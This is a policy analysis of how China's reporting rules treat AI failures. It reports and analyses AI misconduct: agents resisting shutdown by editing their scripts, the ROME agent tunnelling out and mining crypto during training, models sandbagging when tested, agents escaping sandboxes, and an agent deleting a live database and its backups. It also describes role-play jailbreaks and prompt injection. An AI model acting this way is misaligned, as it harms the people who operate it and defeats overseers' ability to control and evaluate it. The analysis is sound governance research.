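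Collecting reports helps defenders. Security companies that see a flaw early can learn to detect attacks before the maker has a fix, and MIIT's mobile app database has a team that helps companies with repairs. But the regulations don't limit how intelligence agencies may use the reports. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019, mostly for products outside China. If a Chinese maker took as long, officials could have the details for a week before users had a fix.

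China's security services find and buy software flaws for their hackers to use, as other governments do. They can also benefit from a law that requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of the regulations came within four months and involved a flaw in Log4j, a free program that developers around the world have built into their products to record events. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company, found that an attacker could take over a server by making Log4j record a specially written line of text.

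On 24 November Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the US non-profit that maintains the software. MIIT learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, just as attackers elsewhere were starting to exploit it. Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from its vulnerability-sharing platform for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

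Alibaba Cloud followed normal international practice when it told the maintainer privately. Its duty to tell MIIT was less obvious, because it had not made Log4j. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers apparently must also report flaws in other companies' code. There are two narrower explanations. Alibaba Cloud sold services that contained Log4j, so MIIT may have treated it as the maker of an affected product. It was also a partner of the platform, and MIIT may have expected more of its partners than the regulations require of everyone. The penalty fits the second explanation best, since MIIT suspended the partnership and is not known to have imposed a fine.

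Whatever the legal basis, the case gave Chinese companies a strong reason to tell MIIT about serious flaws in foreign and open-source software. That matters more now that AI companies are finding many flaws. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of critical or high severity, but has published details of only 53. Those 53 include flaws in Linux and in Apple's Safari browser. Several have numbers from the Ministry of State Security's database, but this does not prove that the ministry saw them early, because the database also catalogues flaws already made public.

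### Two collections of AI flaws

MIIT's collection is the Artificial Intelligence Product Security Vulnerability Database (CAIVD). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, built it to collect and verify flaws in AI products and launched it on 12 December 2025, according to a newswire report on Webull, a share-trading platform. The report describes a system of one main database and five specialised ones, and CAIVD appears to be the newest of the five.

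The Ministry of State Security's database has its own collection, the National Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD), which began work in April 2026. In July the same database launched an alliance whose members must follow common rules for finding, reporting, fixing and disclosing AI flaws, according to the technology site ITBear. AIVD's first technical support units were announced at a conference in Chongqing on 22 September, Chongqing Daily reported. One of them, the security company Venustech, says its work for AIVD is to report and verify flaws, assess them regularly and help in emergencies.

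Another is 360, according to 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026). In 2017, 360's chief executive called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". The two-day duty requires makers to report flaws to MIIT, not to AIVD. But a security company that finds a flaw in someone else's AI product may well report it to AIVD, and foreign AI developers have reason to worry about where the information goes next.

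Neither collection appears to have a published definition of an AI flaw. The 2021 regulations cover security flaws in network products, so the safest reading is that the term means an ordinary security flaw in a product that uses AI. James Brine's *CNNVD-202512-210 Information* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 entry from the Ministry of State Security's main database that fits this reading. The entry concerns DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese language model that could produce an image file containing code that runs in a reader's web browser. Web developers have dealt with this kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting, for decades, and the only new element is that a model wrote the file.

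### What the state publishes

Official warnings in 2026 focused on AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. On 2 April, a bulletin from the Ministry of State Security's database reported a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Trivium linked the bulletin to Beijing's continuing worries about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers.

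In July MIIT's platform warned about Claude Code, a programming agent made by the US company Anthropic. The short notice, in 证券时报's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, contains the following:

- The problem. Claude Code had a "security backdoor" that could cause serious harm. A built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including a user's location and identity markers, to a remote server without consent.
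- The affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.
- Advice. Users should check their computers at once and either remove the affected versions or install the latest one, which no longer contained the code. They should also restrict and monitor the outside connections of programming tools on important networks.

A company's security team could act on this notice within an hour. But an outside expert could not check it, because it includes no technical evidence, no account of how the platform found the mechanism and no response from Anthropic. It also does not give the number of affected users.

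The word "backdoor" is also questionable. Security engineers normally use it for a hidden way into a system, while the notice describes data being sent out. Secretly collecting users' locations would still be a serious privacy problem, but it would be deliberate, not a coding mistake. MIIT is evidently willing to use its vulnerability platform for more than accidental defects, at least when the product is foreign.

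### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Some of the most worrying AI faults involve no faulty code. Suppose the Hangzhou company turns its chatbot into an agent that can run programs. In about 3 of every 100 long tasks, the agent edits its shutdown script so that it can finish its work, even though nobody has attacked it and every program is running as written.

The company could easily give MIIT the product's name and version, but would find the rest of the report difficult. The cause lies somewhere in the billions of numbers the model learned in training, so the most useful technical description would be a set of test instructions and a failure rate. The affected range might include every app that uses the same model. The start of the two days is also unclear, because engineers might see the behaviour once and need weeks of tests to confirm it.

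The rules on publication fit AI flaws even less well. They generally require researchers to wait for a fix before publishing, but retraining a model may only make the faulty behaviour rarer. Wang Lihong of the CAC acknowledged a similar difficulty in September 2026, calling the technology's inherent fragility hard to eradicate, TMTPost reported. If a fault never has a complete fix, researchers might never be allowed to warn the public about it.

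Part of the problem does fit the system. The agent should not have had permission to edit its shutdown script, and the company could report and correct that like any other flaw. The same applies if a malicious web page can trick an agent into ignoring a stop command. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that the international system for numbering flaws should cover the software around a model and not the model itself. This approach would lead to quick repairs but leave no record of the model's tendency to resist shutdown. Another company could give the same model the same permission and never know of the danger.

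Other countries have not solved this either. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked the public whether existing flaw identifiers and severity scores are adequate now that AI is widespread, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). AVID, an independent database of AI flaws, originally classified failures under security, ethics and performance, which suits behavioural faults better.

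MIIT interpreted "backdoor" broadly in the Claude Code notice, so it could probably accept a report about the Hangzhou agent if the company chose to send one. But the company could reasonably argue that the regulations require it to report only the missing permission control. If the company had seen the behaviour in a model it used only for research and had not built into any product, it would probably have no duty to report the behaviour to MIIT.

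## Which AI failures the rules reach: worked cases

The five cases below range from an ordinary data leak to a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory. The DeepSeek leak and the ROME training episode are real. The other three are invented, although AI agents have deleted live databases at companies outside China. Each analysis applies the rules in force in December 2026, even if the event happened earlier.

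### A leak at an AI company

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz reported that the database held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. According to Communications of the ACM, DeepSeek promptly closed off access after Wiz alerted it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

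If the state had not designated DeepSeek's systems as critical infrastructure, the Incident Reporting Measures would give the company four hours from Wiz's warning to report the leak to Zhejiang's cyberspace office, provided the leak was at least "relatively large". The threshold for that is 1 million people. Wiz counted log entries, and one person can generate dozens of them in an afternoon, so its figure doesn't show whether the leak met the threshold. Only DeepSeek could have counted the users, but a million is plausible because its app had just reached number one in Apple's App Store (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

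The company could also argue that nothing had leaked, since there is no public evidence that anyone except Wiz opened the database. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Measures' examples for each level are not exhaustive, so officials could treat the exposure of secret keys as serious in itself.

The Personal Information Protection Law fits the case better, because even a possible leak of any size triggers the duty to report. The law was already in force in January 2025, so DeepSeek probably had that duty. Whether it reported is not public.

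A report would have recorded no AI cause, because the exposure came from a standard database that someone had left open. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless counts it as an AI incident in its public monitor, on the grounds that the breach involved an AI app and harmed its users (*DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information*, 2025). In China the same event would count as a data leak, and only the company's name would suggest a connection with AI.

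### A chatbot that a user tricks into dangerous answers

Suppose a user gets the Hangzhou company's homework chatbot to write instructions for a bomb by asking it to play a chemistry teacher in a war film. Nobody has broken into any system, and the software is running normally.

Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires the company to report both the illegal text and the user to the "relevant authorities" (in CYRILLA's English text), but only after it discovers the conversation. The article sets no deadline.

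The Incident Reporting Measures probably don't apply. Their annex has thresholds for the spread of illegal content, but in Morgan Lewis' translation these cover only websites and platforms that someone has "attacked and tampered with". (The translation includes online platforms at all three reportable levels, which supports JETRO's version of the annex over AnJie Broad's.) A clever prompt doesn't alter the platform, so the next user gets the same chatbot. The Measures would probably apply if an attacker planted hidden instructions that altered the chatbot's replies to everyone, and 10,000 views of the illegal text could then be enough to require a report within four hours.

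Article 14 prescribes no reporting form, so a company's report may omit the AI cause. The company must correct the fault and will probably learn which trick worked, but it could report only that a user obtained bomb instructions and that it has closed the account. Officials would then not learn that the trick also works on every other app that uses the same model.

An AI companion would come under stricter rules. According to the privacy association IAPP, the measures in force since July 2026 require providers to have a programme for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to hand conversations to human staff in emergencies. Some major platforms suspended their role-play features because of the requirements.

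### An agent that deletes a live database

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, deleted the main database of a start-up called PocketOS during a routine task. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) recounts that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that erased months of work. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, and its collection cannot show how often they happen, but they are clearly not isolated events.

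If the same thing happened to an online shop in China, the deletion would fit the first part of the Measures' definition of an incident, which covers harm to data from human action or software defects. Whether the shop must report it depends on the scale of the damage. The 1-million-person threshold applies to leaked personal information, so deleting the records of 2 million customers would not meet it. The shop would have to report if it lost more than 5 million yuan, or if the failure disrupted the daily lives of more than 100,000 people. Morgan Lewis' translation lists shopping and medical care among the services that count.

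A small start-up would therefore probably not have to report to the CAC. A large shopping platform would have four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office, and an operator of critical infrastructure would have one hour to tell its protection department and the police.

In the industries that MIIT oversees, smaller losses can count because, under MIIT's trial emergency plan, damage to a company's own production and operations can raise an incident's grade.

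The database operator has to report the incident, not the developer of the agent or the model. Article 14 doesn't apply because this agent was an internal tool, not a service for the public.

The incident form has no category for a mistake by an AI agent. The closest is probably "operating violations", which also covers an employee who deletes data by accident, so official statistics could record the event as human error. The company is most likely to mention the agent in the closing report, where it explains the cause in its own words.

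In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the state planning agency issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of regulation. On 1 July TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that use agents, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Both documents are guidance, so neither can change the thresholds in the Measures.

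### A model that breaks the rules during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, introduces ROME, an agent for programming and other long tasks. While the researchers were training it, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected serious security violations coming from their servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

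The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for either. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME was stopped, which makes the episode sound shorter and simpler than it does in the paper.

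Article 14 doesn't apply to a model in training, because the public has no access to it. The Incident Reporting Measures have no such exemption, and the agent did some harm to the team's network by taking computing power and weakening the firewall's protection. But the harm was probably far below the thresholds. If renting one advanced chip costs US$2 an hour, the agent would have to occupy 1,000 chips for about two weeks to cause a loss of 5 million yuan.

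The only duty that might have applied is the requirement that operators report suspected crimes to the police immediately. The team may have had to report the episode while it suspected an intruder. That reason to report disappeared once the researchers knew that their own model was responsible, even though this discovery made the episode more important for AI safety.

China's trial measures on AI ethics review, issued in April 2026, cover research inside companies. Article 17 requires the head of a project to promptly report changes in ethical risk to the organisation's own ethics committee or to an outside service centre that reviews projects on its behalf, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Either can suspend the project. A team that had an incident like ROME's today would therefore probably have to report it, but not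 necessarily to the government. The system is new. MIIT launched a pilot in selected provinces in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

The paper's account of the episode mentions no report to the authorities. The public learned of it because the researchers chose to describe it in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper posted on 31 December 2025. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covered it in March. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry with the same date, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), just over two months after the paper was posted.

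### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a Beijing laboratory is testing an unreleased model. The model deliberately does badly on hacking tasks when it detects a test, and does much better when the task appears real. It has harmed no network, leaked no data and produced no illegal text.

None of the channels for incidents, illegal content or software flaws requires a report. The generative AI measures exempt models that the public cannot use, the Incident Reporting Measures apply only when there is harm, and MIIT's two-day rule covers only flaws in products. The ethics measures come closest to requiring a report. Under them, reviewers must consider whether people can control a system, so the project's head would have good reason to tell the ethics committee about the deception.

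The finding could go beyond the company's committee if the project is on a list that requires a second review by government-organised experts. A significant change in risk then requires a new review, and the organisation must report on the project to a national platform. The list includes models that can influence public opinion, which might cover a general chatbot still in development. But Article 26 lets projects skip the expert review if they fall under filing rules that already include ethics requirements. The finding could therefore stay with the committee, and the later generative AI filing has no dedicated section for it.

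Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run many more tests privately, but since they publish so little about released models, they are unlikely to publish much about unreleased ones.

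### The results

| Case | Main rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would the report record an AI cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak at an AI company | Personal Information Protection Law; the Measures if 1 million people are affected | The company to the authorities; under the Measures, to the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours under the Measures | There is none; the report would describe a data leak |
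| User tricks a public chatbot | Article 14 of the generative AI measures | The provider to the "relevant authorities" | None | The bad output, yes; the trick, only if the provider chooses |
| Agent deletes a live database | The Measures, if the damage is large enough; MIIT's rules in its industries | The database's operator to the provincial cyberspace office, or to the protection department and police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Only in the company's own words |
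| Model breaks rules in training | Ethics review measures; the Measures only after large losses | The project's head to the ethics committee or service centre | "Promptly" | Probably, but inside the organisation |
| Unreleased model deceives testers | Ethics review measures | The same; officials only in some listed projects | "Promptly" | Probably, but inside the organisation |

### What decides whether a failure counts

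Small changes to the facts would bring either case under the rules, even if the model's tendency to act against its developers' wishes stayed the same. If ROME had copied the personal information of 1 million customers to the outside computer, Alibaba would have had four hours to report it. If the Beijing laboratory released its deceptive model and the model wrote something illegal for a user, Article 14 would apply.

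The rules therefore mainly cover failures that damage networks or data or produce banned content. The damage usually has to be large, but the Personal Information Protection Law sets no minimum size for leaks of personal information. Banned content has to come from a service that the public can use. A public chatbot that misleads its users with lawful statements may trigger neither reporting duty.

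The behaviour that most worries researchers on advanced AI, such as deception or escape from controls, does not trigger any mandatory report to the state. Officials would normally hear of it only if it also caused an incident that older rules cover, and the report might describe only the incident, not the behaviour that led to it.

### Why near misses and laboratory findings may go unreported

Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the agent at the online shop sends the command to delete the database, but the access key it found has expired. The Measures don't count this as an incident, because the data is intact. Yet the agent behaved as it did in the real accident, and the shop's engineers could learn just as much from it. The agent may also delete data at the next company that uses it, if the key it finds there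 works.

Companies may also fail to recognise an AI failure when they see one. The ROME researchers found the cause only because they had detailed records of their agent's actions and took the time to compare them with the firewall's alerts. A company with worse records might have changed a firewall setting and closed the case as an ordinary security problem. The 2026 police inspections of AI services suggest that many companies would struggle to trace such an event.

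Incentives also discourage disclosure. A laboratory that volunteers a finding about deception before launch invites questions from the CAC, which controls the filing number it needs. The Measures offer possible leniency to companies that report cybersecurity incidents, but a laboratory has no comparable promise if it reports a worrying test result. Regulators may also be reluctant to ask, because, as Wei and Heim point out, a long list of failures can make a regulator look bad.

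There is a reasonable case for leaving most laboratory findings out of the reporting rules. Testers provoke failures on purpose, and a good set of tests can produce thousands in a day. If companies had to report each one, provincial offices could not read them all, and some laboratories might test less to avoid the paperwork. But the rules could still require companies to report some laboratory findings. California's law, for example, leaves out deception that a test was designed to provoke, but it might still cover the Beijing laboratory's model, because the testers were measuring hacking ability and found the deception by accident.

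### What officials can learn without a report

Chinese authorities can learn about incidents without formal reports by telephoning a company, sending inspectors or asking the police to investigate. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to cooperate. One could argue that the gaps in the rules therefore matter less than they seem to, because the authorities can find out whatever they want to know.

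The original Cybersecurity Law of 2016 required network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that were protecting national security or investigating crimes. According to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, providers of public generative AI services must also explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms during inspections. But this list doesn't specifically include failed tests or near misses, and the duty doesn't cover unreleased models.

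There is also good evidence that officials use their powers. The security company Qi An Xin reported that a trade publication had collected 1,026 cybersecurity enforcement cases between January 2019 and May 2020. They involved illegal data sales, damaged systems, altered web pages and similar offences, and all predated public chatbots. The police inspections of 2026 show that enforcement now extends to AI.

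CNCERT learns of many incidents through its own contacts. In its bulletin for 7–13 April 2025, it reported handling 75 incidents with cloud companies, app stores, foreign response teams and others. Of these, 32 crossed borders, and 26 of the cases it singled out were complaints about fake websites. A network like this could detect unusual traffic from an AI agent once that traffic reached the open internet, but it could not detect a model deceiving its testers on a laboratory's own computers.

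State-run tests could fill part of the gap. By July 2026, Chinese authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It addresses data leaks and false statements, among other concerns. Officials who test a model themselves don't have to rely on its developer's account, but they need access to the model.

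Most of the visible enforcement still concerns content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. There appears to be no public case in which Chinese officials obtained a finding about deception or loss of control in a company's unreleased model. Requests for such findings would probably be confidential, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that officials don't make them.

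Informal access probably works well when officials already know what to ask about. After *Let It Flow* appeared, anyone at the CAC who had read it could have called Alibaba and requested the logs. Before that, an official would have needed a tip from an employee or the cloud company, or would have had to ask the right question by chance during an inspection. The Beijing laboratory's finding would be even harder to discover, because it didn't set off an alarm and there was no victim to complain.

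## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials write about AI systems that deceive their testers or resist control, but no company has to report such behaviour to the state. Their main document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The Framework has no system for collecting reports and creates no legal duties. Outsiders can use it to see which risks officials want companies and regulators to watch, and which subjects TC260 may later write standards on.

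Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists a broad range of AI safety risks, including false output, poisoned training data and robots that injure people. It also lists export controls by "certain countries", because they could cut off chips and software. The United States imposes many of those controls, so its officials are unlikely to accept that item.

### How TC260 works

TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the CAC directs its work. Research institutes, universities and companies do much of the drafting. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei alongside the country's most influential government-linked technical institutes. Companies therefore help write guidance that regulators may later apply to them. This probably makes the guidance more practical,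 but it also gives companies an early chance to argue against costly requirements.

The lead drafters changed between versions 2.0 and 3.0. CNCERT organised the work on version 2.0, according to the CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, "and other" bodies. CNCERT may be among them, but the two named drafters lack its long-standing contacts with foreign response teams.

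TC260 can revise the Framework every year because it is only guidance. A national standard takes longer:

1. TC260 chooses a subject and invites organisations to help draft a standard.
2. The drafting group writes a text.
3. TC260 publishes the draft for comment.
4. Experts review the revised text.
5. The national standards authorities approve it and publish it with a number.

The grading of AI risks is an example of how an idea enters this process. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed in general terms that China should grade AI systems. In January 2025 it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the Framework and took comments until 21 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"*. In September 2025 it set out grading factors and levels in version 2.0. Ten days later, it invited organisations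 to help write a formal grading standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. China Briefing has since analysed a draft standard on classifying AI applications.

The process can move quickly when TC260 already has a detailed text. Its guide to safety requirements for generative AI, which is the basis of the tests in the generative AI filing, became a published national standard in about 14 months.

### The three versions

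| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Main classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Grading | A general proposal | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk | A governing principle | A governing principle, applied especially to agents |
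| Practical guidance | By type of organisation or user | By stage of an AI system's life | By stage of an AI system's life |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024) separates inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (such as a model's opacity), from application risks, which come from its use (such as fake videos made for fraud). The last risk it lists is that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that this version sorts risks by type but does not rank them, whereas the EU's AI Act sets requirements according to four levels of risk.

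Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 added derivative risks, the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. (Geopolitechs attributes this third class to version 1.0, but the official English text of that version has only two.) TC260 also wrote more about open-source models and weapons. It warned that terrorists might use AI to find knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended that developers exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data.

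The principle of preventing loss of control also dates from version 2.0, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In version 3.0, TC260 kept the principle, gave loss of control over agents as a leading example, and called for systems to monitor, warn of and respond to such risks.

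Agents are the main new subject in version 3.0. In an interview with China's state broadcaster, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's online actions can now have physical effects, and Wen thinks this is why agents and robots have their own headings.

TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, unsafe tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. The deletion of an online shop's database by the agent that finds a forgotten access key would fall mainly into the first group. The appendix on managing agent risks is nine pages long in the Chinese text, three times the length of the appendix on grading.

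### How the grading works

TC260 grades a risk by the setting in which people use the AI system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer describe the method as fairly high-level, and TC260 expects each industry's regulators to adapt it. The grades below therefore only illustrate how a regulator might apply it.

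Suppose the Hangzhou company offers its homework chatbot to 3 million pupils. It also builds an agent on the same model for a regional electricity company, where 40 engineers let the agent open and close switches on the grid.

| Factor | Homework chatbot | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Children's education | Electricity supply |
| Level of intelligence | Answers questions but takes no action | Plans and acts without approval |
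| Scale | 3 million pupils | 40 engineers |
| Possible grade | Considerable (level 3) | Major (level 4) |

The chatbot's grade comes mostly from the number and age of its users. The agent has very few users, but a mistake could cut off a city's power before an engineer noticed. A regulator who measured scale by the 2 million homes on the grid might grade the agent extremely serious. Industry regulators would need to settle questions such as how to measure scale before they could grade systems consistently.

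The filing systems would treat these two products the other way round, since the company has to file the chatbot but not the grid agent. If the grading method were binding, it would therefore alert officials to dangerous systems that they now have no routine way of finding. Officials would not learn from the grade when one of those systems failed, because it measures potential harm, while the four levels in the Incident Reporting Measures measure harm that has already happened.

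### The incidents in the boxes

Version 3.0 contains boxes that describe AI misbehaviour in unusually concrete terms. The first, on unexpected autonomous behaviour, gives three examples:

- Some models refused to shut down when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result.
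- Some models escaped from a restricted test environment to improve their scores and broke into real outside systems.

The second box concerns cyberattacks that AI systems carry out by themselves. TC260 writes that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, escaped the test environment and connected to outside networks.

TC260 attributes the three examples in the first box only to "industry reports" and names no developer, model or country. At least some appear to be foreign. The third closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent in a cybersecurity exercise got around its restrictions and broke into another company's system. The agent also deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating, according to Sina's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article about a briefing by a United Nations scientific panel. The first example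 resembles experiments that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script.

None of the three examples is identifiably Chinese. ROME, the Alibaba agent that opened an unauthorised connection during training, would fit the second box's general description, but TC260 does not name it. The boxes are therefore not evidence that Chinese companies have been sending TC260 confidential reports of such behaviour. TC260 could have written all three examples from foreign research and news.

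The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the day version 3.0 was released that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. That concern may well be sincere even if the examples are foreign, but a Chinese regulator who wanted to know how often domestic models behave in these ways would need another source.

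### Monitoring and early warning

The fifth principle in version 3.0 calls for China to build up laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The second principle calls on officials to detect risks as they develop and to respond quickly. TC260 describes this approach as "running alongside" the technology, continually adjusting the rules.

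Government, companies and industry bodies have different roles in AI safety governance. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) explains that government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, and that companies should build safety into each stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of testing: companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. Li also says the content and settings of the tests should change as the technology develops.

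This would improve on a single round of tests before launch, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Wang also called for better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and personal information.

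Those gaps concern fairly familiar problems. It is harder to design tests for a model that deliberately hides its abilities, since the model may behave well because it recognises the test. TC260 acknowledges in the first box that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

### Emergency response

Under version 3.0, a company should have internal procedures that let it discover a problem, find its source and deal with it. TC260's separate emergency-response guide for generative AI covers the practical steps.

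Earlier versions of the Framework include some tools a company might use. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended efficient emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. In version 2.0, it added "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs also mentions a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model. The Hangzhou company could use all of these if its homework chatbot began giving dangerous advice, because the company controls the servers the chatbot runs on.

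The tools work less well for open-source models. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that users can remove the safeguards from these models, and that a developer cannot update or repair every copy. If thousands of companies have downloaded a faulty model, the developer can publish a correction but cannot make them install it. This matters particularly in China because its AI companies release many of the world's best open models. Version 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models (full interview with Wen in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), which may discourage misuse but does not repair faulty copies.

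Chinese agencies had handled a smaller emergency before version 3.0 appeared. Zhang and colleagues describe the response when OpenClaw, the open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete e-mails or important business data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. The agencies did not need a new law on agents to respond, but it helped that OpenClaw was a public product whose faults anyone could observe.

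### Sharing information at home and abroad

Within China, the Framework gives industry bodies a role in spreading information about incidents. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the state broadcaster that such bodies can publish collections of AI safety cases and send incident notices to security companies and their customers. They can also bring these companies together to write standards. Version 2.0 of the Framework had already called for shared databases of AI risks, according to Geopolitechs.

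A working exchange of this kind would fill a gap in the Incident Reporting Measures, which do not provide for passing lessons from one company to another. If an online shop's AI agent deleted the shop's database, an industry body could warn other shops the same day without naming the one affected. But the body can share only what its members choose to tell it, and companies may not want competitors to learn of their failures.

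The language on international cooperation is more ambitious but less specific. In the fourth principle of version 3.0, TC260 calls for closer coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for it. In the fifth, TC260 calls for international consensus on governing serious risks such as loss of control over agents. It also wants research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Version 2.0 listed existing forums for cooperation, including the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS.

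Sheehan and Singer found a few places in version 2.0 where TC260 calls for countries to share information about AI threats as they emerge. This gives Chinese diplomats approved wording to cite if they propose an exchange, but it does not specify which incidents officials should share, how quickly, or who must approve the disclosure. Wen is similarly general about cooperation, advising that the major powers first trust one another and that countries learn from each other's rules.

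### The Party and State Council documents of 2025

The call for monitoring, warning and response came from higher authorities than TC260. Zhang and colleagues trace it through several documents.

In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan, which covers emergencies of all kinds, listed AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Chinese disaster officials commonly use the phrase for arrangements in which residents help watch for signs of danger, such as cracks in a hillside before a landslide. The approach suits some AI problems, such as fake videos, but residents cannot see a model deceiving its testers.

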